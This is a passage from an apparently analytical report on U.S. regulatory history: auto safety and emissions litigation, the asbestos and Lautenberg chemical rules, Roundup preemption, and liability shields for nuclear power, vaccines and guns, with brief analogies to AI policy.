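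The suits may have mattered most through their effect on NHTSA. In *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), Mashaw and Harfst argue, as they first did at length in 1990, that judges made it hard for the agency to set standards and easy for it to order recalls, so it gradually moved from standards to recalls.

The results differed because the agency had to prove more to defend a standard than to win a recall case. A standard required real-world evidence that a technology was practical, often before many cars had it. That evidence could not accumulate because companies could sue before trying to comply. In a recall case, the agency had to show only that more than a trivial number of safety-related parts had failed, even if nobody had been hurt.

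NHTSA lost six of the ten suits over its rules between 1968 and 1978, but won several leading recall cases. Recalls rose from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–1970 to more than 39 million in 1976–1980. By the agency's own account, no major new standard took effect between 1974 and 1986. An industry executive reportedly said that if companies kept regulators busy with small matters, "they never get to the big ones".

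If Mashaw and Harfst are right, this was a poor trade for safety. A federal survey attributed 2.4% of 5,471 crashes to the condition of the vehicle, which includes worn tires and neglected brakes as well as defects. Standard 208 and six other standards from the early 1970s or before accounted for about 97% of the lives that federal car standards saved in 2002.

Coglianese disputed the argument before a Senate subcommittee in 2013. He said that NHTSA had kept issuing a substantial body of rules, that recalls had not risen after the agency lost cases over rules or won cases over recalls, and that courts had not struck down its rules at a high rate. He agreed that its output had fallen from an average of 49 final rule documents a year in 1967–1976 to 19 a year in the following decade. Mashaw and Harfst replied that most later rules did little. In a 2004 NHTSA study, 50 of 59 standards had a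 negligible effect, or none that the agency could show, on the cost or weight of passenger cars.

That reply supports the claim that rulemaking weakened, but not that judges were the main cause. Mashaw and Harfst say the quiet years after 1986 had more causes than were needed to explain them. Reagan's appointees sent proposals back for endless study, and John Dingell, a powerful congressman from Michigan, blocked safety bills in the House. Car makers also played a smaller part in the lawsuits than the totals suggest. Tire, truck and parts businesses brought five of the six successful suits. The car companies won in 1972, then lost in 1973 and 1975.

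NHTSA returned to writing standards after about 2000, but mostly for equipment that manufacturers were already installing. These rules had less effect, and companies had little reason to sue over them. A lack of lawsuits may therefore mean only that a regulator is requiring very little.

### The emissions suits and the 2009 deal

Federal law bars states from setting their own limits on pollution from new cars, but California may set stricter limits if the EPA grants it a waiver, and other states may then copy them. In 2002 California passed the first state law to limit greenhouse gases from cars.

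Car makers and dealers sued to block California's limits on carbon dioxide emissions from cars, both there and in states that had copied them. A car's carbon dioxide emissions depend almost entirely on how much fuel it burns, so they argued that the limits were really fuel economy standards, which only the federal government may set. Judges in Vermont and California rejected the argument in 2007. That December, the EPA gave the companies a reprieve by refusing California the waiver it needed to enforce the limits.

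By the spring of 2009 the car makers were in a much weaker position. They had lost in two courts, more than a dozen states planned to follow California, and President Obama had told the EPA to reconsider the waiver. General Motors and Chrysler were also relying on federal loans to survive.

That May the White House announced a deal. The federal government would set national greenhouse gas and fuel economy standards for the 2012 to 2016 models, rising to an average of 35.5 miles per gallon. California would treat any car that met the federal standards as meeting its own. In return, the companies would drop their suits and accept the waiver. Jody Freeman, who had described this kind of bargain two years earlier in her paper with DeShazo, helped negotiate the deal as a White House official.

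A second agreement in 2011 extended the standards to 2025, with a target of 54.5 miles per gallon. It also scheduled a review of the limits that would apply from 2022, which the companies had wanted in case the targets proved unrealistic. The EPA's estimate of average on-road fuel economy for new vehicles rose from about 22 miles per gallon in the 2009 model year to about 25 in 2016 and 27 in 2023. These figures are lower than the targets because the targets used laboratory tests and allowed various credits.

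The bargain consisted of agency rules, a waiver that the EPA could try to withdraw, and promises by California and the companies, and none of it was in a new statute.

### The industry splits

After President Trump took office in 2017, the companies' main trade group asked his administration to reopen the review, which the Obama EPA had rushed to complete. In 2018 the administration went further than the companies had asked, proposing to freeze the standards at 2020 levels and revoke California's waiver. This threatened the companies with years of litigation and two sets of rules. Seventeen of them wrote to Trump in June 2019 to ask for a compromise.

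In July 2019 Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed with California to cut emissions by about 3.7% a year through model year 2026, compared with nearly 5% under the Obama standards, and to recognize the state's authority to set its own standards. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation of the four companies, then closed it without charges. In September the Trump administration revoked the waiver that gave California that authority. When California sued, General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler joined the case on the federal government's side. AI companies have split in a similar way over state safety laws.

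General Motors left the case weeks after Joe Biden won the 2020 election, and Toyota and Fiat Chrysler's successor followed in early 2021. The EPA restored the waiver in 2022, before any court had decided whether the revocation was lawful.

### What Congress did in 2025

California then went much further and required every new car sold there to be electric, hydrogen-powered or a plug-in hybrid by 2035. The Biden EPA approved a waiver for the rule in December 2024. Two months later, the Trump administration sent that waiver and two for trucks to Congress under the Congressional Review Act. That law lets Congress cancel an agency's rule with a simple majority in the Senate, and it stops the agency from issuing a similar rule later unless Congress agrees. The Senate's parliamentarian and Congress's audit office both considered the waivers not covered by the law, but Congress canceled all three,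 and Trump signed the resolutions in June 2025.

Toyota, General Motors and others had lobbied for relief, as Shepardson (2026) notes in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*. So had the industry's main trade group, whose members include the four companies that had reached a deal with California. Those companies had agreed to gradual emissions cuts, not an end to gasoline cars, so supporting the repeal did not strictly break their word, though it suggests that the deal had won little loyalty.

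The federal half of the arrangement ended too when the EPA repealed all its greenhouse gas limits on vehicles in February 2026. Opponents challenged the repeal in court.

In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four more California waivers, one of them from 2009. Lawmakers were preparing to vote on the waivers in September, but California sued, and on September 2 Judge Beryl Howell issued a preliminary injunction ordering the agency to restore the earlier position as far as it could. As Mindock (2026) explains in *A federal judge just suggested that EPA's Zeldin may have misled Congress*, the Congressional Review Act generally covers rules but not orders, and Howell found that California would probably win its argument that the waivers were not rules. California's suit over the 2025 repeal was still pending in September. That suit may be harder to win, because Congress has already voted and judges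 are reluctant to examine how Congress follows its own procedures.

The airbag rule survived the Reagan administration because an agency must give good reasons for a repeal, and the reasons NHTSA gave in 1981 did not satisfy the Supreme Court. But a new administration can try again with better reasons, and Congress can repeal a rule without giving any. California's emissions waivers were exposed to both risks. The airbag requirement has been in a statute since 1991, so only another act of Congress could remove it, and car makers were already making money from airbags when that statute passed. They never came to profit from California's limits, and those that disliked the limits only had to wait for a friendlier government.

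| Episode | What the companies gave | What they got | Did it last? | Did it make anything safer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting passive restraints, 1971 to 1984 | Legal fees and their support for weaker alternatives | Years of delay and, after *Geier*, protection from suits over missing airbags | The 1972 win and the 1981 repeal did not | No, it postponed a device that saves lives |
| The 1991 airbag law | Airbags in every new car | An easier timetable | Yes | Yes, though most companies were already installing airbags |
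| The 2009 emissions deal | Their lawsuits, and stricter limits | One national standard | No, it began to unravel in 2017 | Yes while it lasted, through lower emissions that outsiders could test |
| The 2019 terms with California | Cuts of about 3.7% a year | Predictable rules in California | Only through the 2026 models, by design | Somewhat, but less than the standards they replaced |

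## Chemical makers: a court victory over asbestos rules and the 2016 statute that followed

In 1991 asbestos companies persuaded a federal appeals court to throw out a nationwide ban, and the EPA all but gave up banning chemicals. State legislatures and retailers began restricting chemicals themselves, and by 2009 the chemical industry was asking Congress for a stronger federal law. Congress passed one in 2016.

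### The burden of proof in the 1976 Act

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covers most industrial chemicals, but not pesticides, drugs or food. It let about 62,000 chemicals already on the market stay there without review. To order companies to test one of them, the EPA usually had to show that the chemical might be dangerous, which was hard to do without tests.

Restricting a chemical was harder still. The agency had to show an "unreasonable risk" to health or the environment, weigh the economic costs, and choose the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately. If a company sued, judges had to strike down the rule unless substantial evidence supported it, a stricter test than they usually apply to agency rules.

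### What the court required in 1991

The EPA began work on asbestos in 1979. A panel reviewed more than 100 studies, and the agency concluded that no level of exposure was safe. In 1989 it issued a ban on almost all asbestos products, to take effect in three stages. It estimated that the ban would cost $450 million to $800 million and save 202 lives, or 148 if lives saved in the future were discounted the way future costs are.

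Manufacturers and trade groups sued. In the Fifth Circuit's *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi accepted that asbestos was toxic and that the agency could use the Act against it. But the judges found that the EPA had compared only two situations, a total ban and no new regulation at all. The five versions of the ban it had considered differed only in their dates. Before banning a product, the court held, the agency had to:

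1. Decide what level of risk was acceptable, which did not have to be zero.
2. Start with the mildest measures in the statute, such as warning labels, and estimate the costs and benefits of each before moving to a stricter one.
3. Show that none of the milder measures would bring the risk down to the acceptable level.
4. Consider the dangers of whatever would replace the product, and make a stronger case if no replacement existed.

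The court also objected to how the EPA weighed costs against benefits. Banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives, at a cost of $43 million to $76 million each. The EPA replied that the ban would save more people after 2000, when its estimates ended. The judges refused to let the agency rely on benefits it had not measured, and pointed out that a 20-year-old starting work at the time would still be at risk for more than 30 years after 2000.

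This was a fair criticism, but the omission made the ban look worse than it was. The pipe ban was not worth its cost, but it is not clear that the same was true of the whole rule. Even on the EPA's short horizon, the rule cost about $3 million to $5.4 million for each life saved, using the discounted count of lives. In 2006 dollars that is very roughly $5 million to $9 million, close to the $7.4 million that the agency later adopted as its standard value of preventing a death.

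The court sent the rule back to the EPA. After a clarification that November, the ban applied only to new uses of asbestos and a few products that companies had already stopped making, so the industry could keep selling every asbestos product still on the market.

### Why the agency stopped banning chemicals

The judges had left the EPA free to do the missing calculations and try again, but it never did, and the government did not ask the Supreme Court to review the case. Rothschild (2024) writes that the agency never again tried to prohibit a chemical under the Act, which people long regarded as a dead letter.

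The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, reported in 2005 that the EPA had restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals under the Act. All five restrictions predated the 1991 ruling, and Congress had specifically ordered one of them, on the industrial coolants called PCBs. The agency had therefore rarely used the power even before it lost. But after ten years of work on asbestos, one of the best-documented carcinogens, failed in court, staff had little reason to expect better results with a chemical they knew less about.

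Asbestos use in the United States nearly disappeared without a ban. Consumption fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to roughly 55,000 in 1989, and kept falling after the ruling. Injury suits probably contributed more to the decline than the EPA did. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) notes that *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), the case that opened the modern era of asbestos litigation, came from the same appeals court. Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of injury claims.

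### States and shops fill the gap

The 1976 Act overrode state law mainly where the EPA had acted, so when the agency pulled back, states were free to write their own rules. The campaign group Safer Chemicals, Healthy Families counted 71 chemical safety laws that 18 states passed between 2003 and 2010. Washington and Maine restricted a flame retardant called decaBDE in 2007. Minnesota banned bisphenol A, an ingredient of hard plastics, from baby bottles in 2009. A 2008 California law let a state agency require manufacturers to look for safer ingredients.

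Retailers restricted some chemicals without waiting for legislation. Walmart and Toys "R" Us announced in 2008 that they would stop selling baby bottles made with bisphenol A. In 2015 Home Depot and Lowe's told suppliers to remove phthalates, a group of plastic softeners, from vinyl flooring. Chemical makers could not sue over these decisions, and retailers did not have to prove anything before dropping a product.

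The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade body, had long defended the 1976 Act, but in August 2009 it published ten principles for modernizing the law and asked Congress to give the EPA more power. The European Union had adopted a much stricter system in 2006, and American companies now faced different rules in different states, a situation in which the theory of defensive preemption predicts that an industry will seek federal regulation. A national standard alone would not solve their other problem, which was that buyers did not trust a regulator that had failed to ban asbestos, so the EPA's approval was worth little to the companies it regulated.

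### The bargain in the Lautenberg Act

Agreement took another seven years, largely because of a dispute over how far the new law should override state laws. Frank Lautenberg, a New Jersey Democrat who had introduced stricter bills since 2005, joined the Louisiana Republican David Vitter on a compromise in May 2013 and died two weeks later. In March 2015 Hearst newspapers reported that the file properties of a draft of the next Senate version listed the American Chemistry Council as its origin. The council, a trade body, replied that this did not show it had written the text. Some environmental groups supported the bill, and others opposed it as a gift to the industry.

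The House passed the final version 403 to 12 on May 24, 2016. The Senate approved it by voice vote on June 7, and President Obama signed it on June 22. Because the House margin was so wide, neither party had much reason to reopen the deal after an election.

The Act removed the "least burdensome" requirement. The EPA now ignores cost when deciding whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, and must take into account people who are especially exposed, such as workers. If it finds such a risk, it must act, and it considers cost only when choosing how. The agency can order tests directly, and it must reach a finding on each new chemical before a company may start making it. It must finish evaluations within three years, or three and a half with an extension, and final rules normally follow within two years.

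The industry also agreed to pay fees of up to $25 million a year or a quarter of the program's costs, whichever was lower. In return it got preemption, a trade that some federal AI bills now copy.

The 2016 statute blocks state action at two points. Once the EPA publishes the scope of an evaluation, no state may adopt a new restriction on that chemical until the agency finishes or its deadline passes, whichever comes first. This pause did not apply to the first ten chemicals. The second block is permanent and applies if the EPA finds that a chemical poses no unreasonable risk or issues a final rule to control it. States then may not restrict the same uses because of the same risks, and most of their existing restrictions lapse.

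Several kinds of state law are exempt:

- Restrictions on a particular chemical that a state had adopted before April 22, 2016.
- Anything a state does under a law that was in force on August 31, 2003. This protects California's Proposition 65, which requires warnings about carcinogens, and the Massachusetts law on reducing the use of toxic chemicals.
- Reporting and monitoring requirements, rules identical to the federal ones, and most laws on air, water and waste.

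States can also apply for waivers, and the Act preserves injury suits under state law. The Act sets a ceiling on state regulation, but only for the chemicals and uses that the EPA has dealt with. Companies therefore have a reason to want some federal rules, as long as they are mild.

### Late evaluations

The EPA has missed most of its deadlines for evaluating chemicals. Of the first ten evaluations, only the one on methylene chloride, a solvent in paint strippers, appeared by the extended deadline of June 2020. The others followed over the next seven months. The agency named 20 more chemicals in December 2019 and missed the June 2023 deadline for all of them. The first of those evaluations, on a flame retardant called TCEP, came out in September 2024.

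The pause on state laws ends when the deadline passes, so the delays let states act again on those 20 chemicals. States also kept legislating on chemicals that the EPA had not begun to evaluate. In 2021 Maine passed a law to phase out PFAS, a large family of long-lasting chemicals, from almost all products, and Minnesota followed in 2023.

The program would be slow even if it ran on schedule. The Act requires the EPA to keep at least 20 evaluations under way. If the agency completed 20 every three and a half years, it would need 175 years to evaluate 1,000 of the roughly 42,000 chemicals in commerce.

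### Asbestos returns to the same court

In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported. The rule covers brake parts, gaskets and the filters that some plants use to make chlorine, with phase-out periods ranging from months to 12 years. The Trump administration began to reconsider the rule in 2025, then abandoned the effort that July.

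The American Chemistry Council and three state chemical associations challenged the ban as too strict, while the steelworkers' union, public health groups and firefighters challenged it as too weak. On November 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit, which had voided the 1989 ban, dismissed every challenge in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* without deciding whether the rule was lawful.

None of the challengers had shown in time that the rule harmed them, which federal courts require of anyone who sues. The trade associations had done little more than assert that the rule directly affected their members. Olin, a chlorine maker that the ban regulated directly, had withdrawn in May. The union had raised the question of harm only in a footnote and had not named one exposed worker. The court would not search for the missing evidence itself, explaining, as Gelman quotes it, that "we don't fill in the blanks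 for petitioners." It also refused to consider statements that the parties filed after the hearing.

The ban therefore survived because of shortcomings in its opponents' briefs, and the EPA might well have lost if the judges had ruled on the substance. On September 15, 2026, another panel of the same court vacated the agency's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, along with the risk finding behind it. According to *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026), the court found the EPA's risk analysis arbitrary and at odds with the Act's requirement to use the best available science, and faulted the agency for dismissing information in the record without strong reasons.

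The first Trump administration had found in 2020 that methylene chloride posed an unreasonable risk in 47 of the 53 uses it examined (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review*). The challenge was the first to a rule under the 2016 mandate, and the American Chemistry Council was among the plaintiffs. The trade group had accepted the statute but was suing over a rule the statute required, much as Philip Morris has done with picture warnings on cigarette packs.

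The 2016 Act removed only one of the two obstacles that stopped the 1989 ban. It dropped the "least burdensome" test but kept the requirement for substantial evidence, which the methylene chloride rule failed to meet. A federal appeals court in Washington relied on the same standard in 2024 when it threw out an order to test a chemical, according to *DC Circuit tosses EPA chemical test orders* (Borst, 2024). Environmental groups can use the standard too. In *Alaska Community Action on Tox v. USEPA* (2026), the Ninth Circuit ruled that the EPA lacked substantial evidence for its decision not to restrict decaBDE further.

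The industry's win over methylene chloride should also leave states free to restrict the solvent again, because preemption depends on a final rule or a finding of no unreasonable risk, and neither is now in place.

### Attempts to reopen the Act

Congress had a reason to return to the subject because the EPA's authority to collect the fees was due to expire on September 30, 2026. The fees pay for about a quarter of the agency's review of new chemicals, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate EPW Committee Examines Draft TSCA Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act* (2026). The Environmental Law Institute's *TSCA Legislative Action in 2026* (2026) reports broad support for renewing the fees in some form and five congressional hearings on the Act since 2025.

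Republicans on a House subcommittee released a draft bill in January 2026 that would give the EPA more detailed instructions on how to evaluate existing chemicals and control their risks. A Senate committee's draft, released in February, focused on speeding up reviews of new chemicals. Bloomberg Law's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026) reports that it would also extend the fees for 20 years. At the House subcommittee's January hearing, its senior Democrat, Paul Tonko, said he had serious concerns and contrasted the House draft with the years of bipartisan meetings behind the 2016 Act. In August more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the law.

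Neither draft had become law by mid-November. In *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, Aidala (2026) thought Congress might still renew the fees before Democrats take control of both houses in January, but probably would not make larger changes.

### Bayer tries every route at once

Bayer, a German company, bought Monsanto, the maker of the weedkiller Roundup, in 2018. Tens of thousands of users claimed that Roundup's active ingredient, glyphosate, had given them cancer. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic in 2015. The EPA has maintained that glyphosate is probably not carcinogenic, and approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning.

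In 2020 Bayer agreed to pay up to $10.9 billion to settle most of the claims, without admitting fault. It kept fighting others, arguing that federal pesticide law overrides them. That law lets states ban a pesticide but bars them from requiring labels "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Bayer said a jury verdict over a missing warning amounted to such a requirement.

Monsanto wanted a precedent as much as a win, as Galanter's theory of repeat players would predict. After a judge in a Georgia case ruled in its favor, the company settled on terms that paid the plaintiff to appeal. The appeals court ruled against Monsanto, but in 2024 another appeals court accepted the company's argument, and that disagreement made a Supreme Court hearing more likely.

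Bayer also lobbied for state laws under which an EPA-approved label would count as sufficient warning. Legislators introduced such bills in about a dozen states in 2025, and North Dakota and Georgia passed them. The bill passed only the Senate in Iowa and only the House in Missouri. In Congress, Bayer and farm groups supported bills to make the preemption explicit, and House Republicans put similar language into a farm bill and a spending bill. None of the federal measures had become law when the Supreme Court ruled. Asking Congress for preemption could have undercut Bayer's claim that the law already provided it, so supporters presented the bills as confirming existing law.

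John Durnell of St. Louis used Roundup for years and developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million for Monsanto's failure to warn him. The Supreme Court settled the matter on June 25, 2026, when it reversed the judgment by seven votes to two in *Monsanto v. Durnell*. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that Durnell's claim would require Monsanto to add a cancer warning to the label, which federal law forbids states to demand. Justice Gorsuch joined Justice Jackson's dissent.

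Unlike the state laws Bayer had won, the ruling applies nationwide. Dechert, a law firm, expects the reasoning to cover over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and some foods, because similar statutes govern their labels. Claims over a pesticide's defective design or manufacture can still go ahead, because the Court held in 2005 that they fall outside the same clause. Congress could also rewrite the clause.

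The litigation did change one product. Bayer announced in 2021 that it would replace glyphosate in weedkillers for American home gardeners from 2023, and said its only reason was to reduce the risk of lawsuits. *Durnell* weakens that kind of pressure without adding a duty to test or warn. Whether this makes anyone less safe depends on whether glyphosate causes cancer. The EPA's assessment does not firmly support the label, because an appeals court found in 2022 that the agency's conclusion that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer lacked substantial evidence.

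| Episode | What the companies gave | What they got | Did it last? | Did it make anything safer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suing over the 1989 asbestos ban | Legal fees, and later the public's trust in their regulator | Freedom to keep selling asbestos, and a regulator that stopped banning chemicals | Until 2016 | No, though injury suits drove most asbestos off the market |
| The 2016 Lautenberg Act | Fees and mandatory reviews | Preemption wherever the EPA finishes its work | Yes, but courts have struck down one of its main rules | Somewhat, chiefly through the asbestos ban, but slowly |
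| Suing over the 2024 rules | Legal fees | The end of the methylene chloride rule, but not of the asbestos ban | The methylene chloride ruling has so far | No |
| Bayer's defense of Roundup, 2018 to 2026 | Up to $10.9 billion in the 2020 settlement, plus lobbying | Protection from claims over missing warnings | Yes so far | No, though fear of lawsuits took glyphosate out of home garden products |

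## Nuclear power, vaccines and guns: statutes that limit what companies can be sued for

Car makers and Bayer won protection from some injury suits by persuading the Supreme Court that existing federal law blocked those suits. Owners of nuclear plants, vaccine makers and gun makers got their protection from Congress, in statutes passed in 1957, 1986 and 2005. Some AI liability bills borrow from these statutes, which differ greatly in what Congress asked of each industry in return.

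### Nuclear power: insurance up to a cap

In the 1950s the federal government wanted private companies to build nuclear power plants. A 1957 study for the federal Atomic Energy Commission estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of property damage. Insurers offered at most $60 million of coverage per plant. According to the Department of Energy (2021), Congress acted because companies might otherwise have withdrawn. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required plant owners to buy the available insurance, provided up to $500 million more in government money, and capped total liability at the sum of the two.

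In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's share with payments from the industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes three sources of money, which would pay in this order:

1. **Private insurance.** Each site carries $500 million of coverage. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025.
2. **Industry-wide payments.** If damages exceed $500 million, every reactor owner pays an equal share of the rest, up to about $158 million per reactor. The 95 reactors in the pool would provide about $15 billion.
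3. **A surcharge.** If that may not be enough, each owner pays up to 5% more, or about $7.9 million per reactor.

The total, in billions of dollars, is 0.5 + 95 × 0.158 + 95 × 0.0079, or about 16.3. The companies owe nothing above that amount. Congress has promised only to consider whether victims need more help.

The largest test came in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses, reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and settled a class action over economic losses. By the time the last case ended in 2003, they had paid about $71 million, roughly half of the $140 million of private coverage available at the time of the accident. The owner lost far more, since cleaning up the reactor cost about $1 billion. The commission later required every site to carry property insurance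 for cleanup, now at least $1.06 billion.

Congress renewed the Act in 2024, extending it from 2025 to 2065. Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024) notes that lawmakers also quadrupled, to $2 billion, the coverage for Energy Department contractors in accidents abroad. They left the terms for commercial reactors unchanged. Earlier renewals gave Congress a regular occasion to raise the industry's payments, as it did in 1988 and 2005, but the next renewal is almost 40 years away. The payments per reactor still rise with inflation every five years.

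### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics call the cap a subsidy because plant owners do not have to insure against damage above it. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, defends the system by saying it costs taxpayers very little. Both claims can be true, because this kind of subsidy costs the government nothing until a catastrophe happens.

Estimates of its value vary widely. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor per year in 1990. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of power from a new plant.

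The answer depends mostly on the chance of an accident too large for the pool. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that compensating people harmed by the Fukushima accident would cost 7.9 trillion yen, then about $70 billion. An accident on that scale in the United States would leave about $54 billion uncovered. If the chance were 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year, the expected uncovered loss would be $540,000 per reactor per year, close to the budget office's figure, and if it were 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would be $5.4 million. An insurer would charge more than the expected loss, because a single claim that large could bankrupt it.

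However, removing the cap would not enable a utility to pay $70 billion. A company worth $10 billion would go bankrupt, and its victims would get only what its assets fetched. The better argument for the Act is that the pool pays more than most owners could. This argument justifies requiring the pool more than it justifies excusing a company that still has money after the pool runs out.

### Vaccines: a no-fault fund in place of most lawsuits

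In the 1980s many parents sued over DTP, a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, which they blamed for seizures and brain damage. Later research attributed many such cases to a genetic form of epilepsy. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), parents filed nine suits between 1978 and 1981 but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. The suits led two of the three American manufacturers to leave the market. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, doctors ran short.

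Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Someone who claims an injury from a covered vaccine must file a petition against the health secretary before suing the manufacturer, unless the claim is for $1,000 or less. *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains how officials called special masters decide the petitions. If the injury is listed in the official Vaccine Injury Table and began within the listed time, the petitioner does not have to prove that the vaccine caused it. For any other injury, the petitioner must show that the vaccine probably caused it.

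A tax of 75 cents a dose pays for the awards. Petitioners can recover medical costs and lost earnings but no punitive damages. The program pays the lawyers of petitioners who win and of many who lose. It pays $250,000 for a death, an amount Congress has not changed since 1986. Had it kept pace with inflation, it would be about three times as large. A petitioner who rejects the outcome, or who has waited 240 days without a decision, may sue the manufacturer.

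The Act also imposed duties that outsiders can check. Doctors and nurses must give patients written information about each vaccine, record its manufacturer and lot number, and report certain reactions to the government. Manufacturers must keep records of how they made and tested each batch, and face civil penalties of up to $100,000 for destroying or falsifying them. The health department must promote safer childhood vaccines and report to Congress every two years. In 2018, in response to a lawsuit by an anti-vaccine group, the department said it could find none of its reports to Congress.

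### Bruesewitz and the limits of a later lawsuit

Hannah Bruesewitz was six months old in 1992 when she had seizures within a day of a DTP shot. She was left with lasting disabilities. A special master rejected her claim, so her parents sued Wyeth, which had bought the vaccine's maker, Lederle. They argued that the company should have sold a safer version of the vaccine.

The Act bars claims for side effects that were "unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and carried proper warnings. The parents argued that the company had to prove in each case that the side effect was "unavoidable" by showing that no safer design had been available. The Court rejected that reading six to two, in an opinion by Justice Scalia. The clause mentions preparation and warnings but not design, so the majority concluded that Congress had taken the design as given and barred all claims over it.

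Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that this left no one responsible for making manufacturers improve vaccines already on the market. The FDA approves vaccines, but she doubted that it would push companies to replace one that still worked. The historical evidence for her argument is mixed. Manufacturers replaced the old whooping cough component in the 1990s with one that caused fewer reactions, but the lawsuits before 1986 had given them a strong reason to start developing it.

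### How many people the program has paid

The program paid few people in its first two decades and many more since. According to *Data & Statistics* (2026), a report from HRSA, the health agency that helps run the program, special masters and judges had decided 26,670 petitions by August 2026, and 13,310 petitioners had received compensation. The program has spent about $5.6 billion. A third of all dismissals came in 2011 and 2012, because special masters were then clearing thousands of petitions that blamed vaccines for autism.

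Of the petitions filed between 2006 and 2024 that have been decided, 74% ended in compensation. HRSA concludes that about one person received compensation per million vaccine doses, but its own counts (11,050 people and 5.65 billion doses) give nearly two. About 60% of compensation comes from settlements in which the government did not conclude that a vaccine caused the injury, so most payments do not prove that one did.

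Flu vaccines account for three-quarters of those 11,050 cases. The law still allows only eight special masters, though people now file about 1,300 petitions a year. A decision takes two to three years.

The program looks generous compared with the one for COVID-19 vaccines, which a different statute covers. That law gives manufacturers broader immunity, and injured people apply to HRSA instead of a court. By June 2026 the agency had decided 8,004 claims and found 149 eligible, under 2%, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). The two programs' rates are not directly comparable, because the COVID-19 program covers only serious injuries and requires stronger proof, but the gap shows that a liability shield alone guarantees little to injured people.

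### Attempts to change the vaccine bargain

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who founded an anti-vaccine group before becoming health secretary in 2025, can change much of the program without Congress. He controls the Vaccine Injury Table, though courts can review his changes. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mike Lee and Rand Paul aim to repeal vaccine maker liability shield* (2026), he has floated adding autism to the table or widening the definitions of two brain conditions so that some autism cases would qualify. Families could then claim compensation without proving that a vaccine was responsible, though large studies have found no link between vaccines and autism. He has also removed at least four of the nine members of the commission that advises on the program, according to STAT's *RFK Jr. is moving to remake a little-known vaccine panel*.

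In January 2026 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped recommending that all children get six vaccines, including the flu vaccine. The Congressional Research Service's *CDC's Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule* (2026) explains how that could weaken the liability shield. The program adds vaccines that the CDC recommends "for routine administration", so Kennedy might argue that a vaccine without such a recommendation no longer belongs on the Table. If he removed the flu vaccine, injured people could sue its makers directly, but the makers would still owe the tax until Congress repealed it. It is unclear whether he has that power, because the statute does not mention removing a vaccine and no court has ruled on the question. A federal judge in Massachusetts suspended the new schedule in March, and the government appealed.

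Some Republicans want to go further. In February 2026 Senators Rand Paul and Mike Lee introduced the End the Vaccine Carveout Act, which would let people sue manufacturers without first petitioning the federal compensation program and end the immunity for COVID-19 vaccines. The House version began with 29 sponsors, all Republicans. A spokesman for PhRMA, the drug makers' trade group, warned that changes to the program could threaten the vaccine supply. He also said that the program "doesn't shield manufacturers from liability", which is hard to reconcile with *Bruesewitz*.

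In October 2026 Kennedy also opened a clinic at the National Institutes of Health for people who report health problems after vaccination. The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries* reports that he has proposed that his department pay doctors to report suspected injuries and require electronic health records to capture them. Better reporting could help researchers detect real side effects. But paying for reports will also increase their number, and an illness reported after a vaccination was not necessarily caused by the vaccine.

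### Guns: one company settles and its customers revolt

Starting with New Orleans in October 1998, more than 30 cities and counties sued gun makers, encouraged by the states' success against tobacco companies. They wanted to recover what they had spent on policing and treating gun violence. They argued that the companies left out safety devices that would have prevented accidents, and kept supplying dealers who sold to criminals. Courts dismissed many of the suits, often because they found the companies' conduct too far removed from the shootings, but the legal bills hurt gun makers financially because they were small compared with tobacco companies.

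In March 2000 Smith & Wesson, then the largest American handgun maker, signed an agreement with the Clinton administration and several local governments. The company promised to:

- supply external locks with its handguns at once and build in internal locks within two years;
- spend 2% of its revenue on developing guns that only an authorized person could fire;
- sell only through dealers that followed a code of conduct, which barred them from completing a sale before the background check came back.

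In return, the administration dropped its threat to sue on behalf of public housing authorities, and many of the cities agreed to drop the company from their lawsuits.

The National Rifle Association denounced the deal, and gun owners and dealers boycotted the company. Its sales collapsed, and its chief executive left that year. Tomkins, its British owner, had bought the company for about $112 million in 1987 and sold it in 2001 for $15 million plus the assumption of debt. No other large manufacturer signed, and the Bush administration never enforced the agreement.

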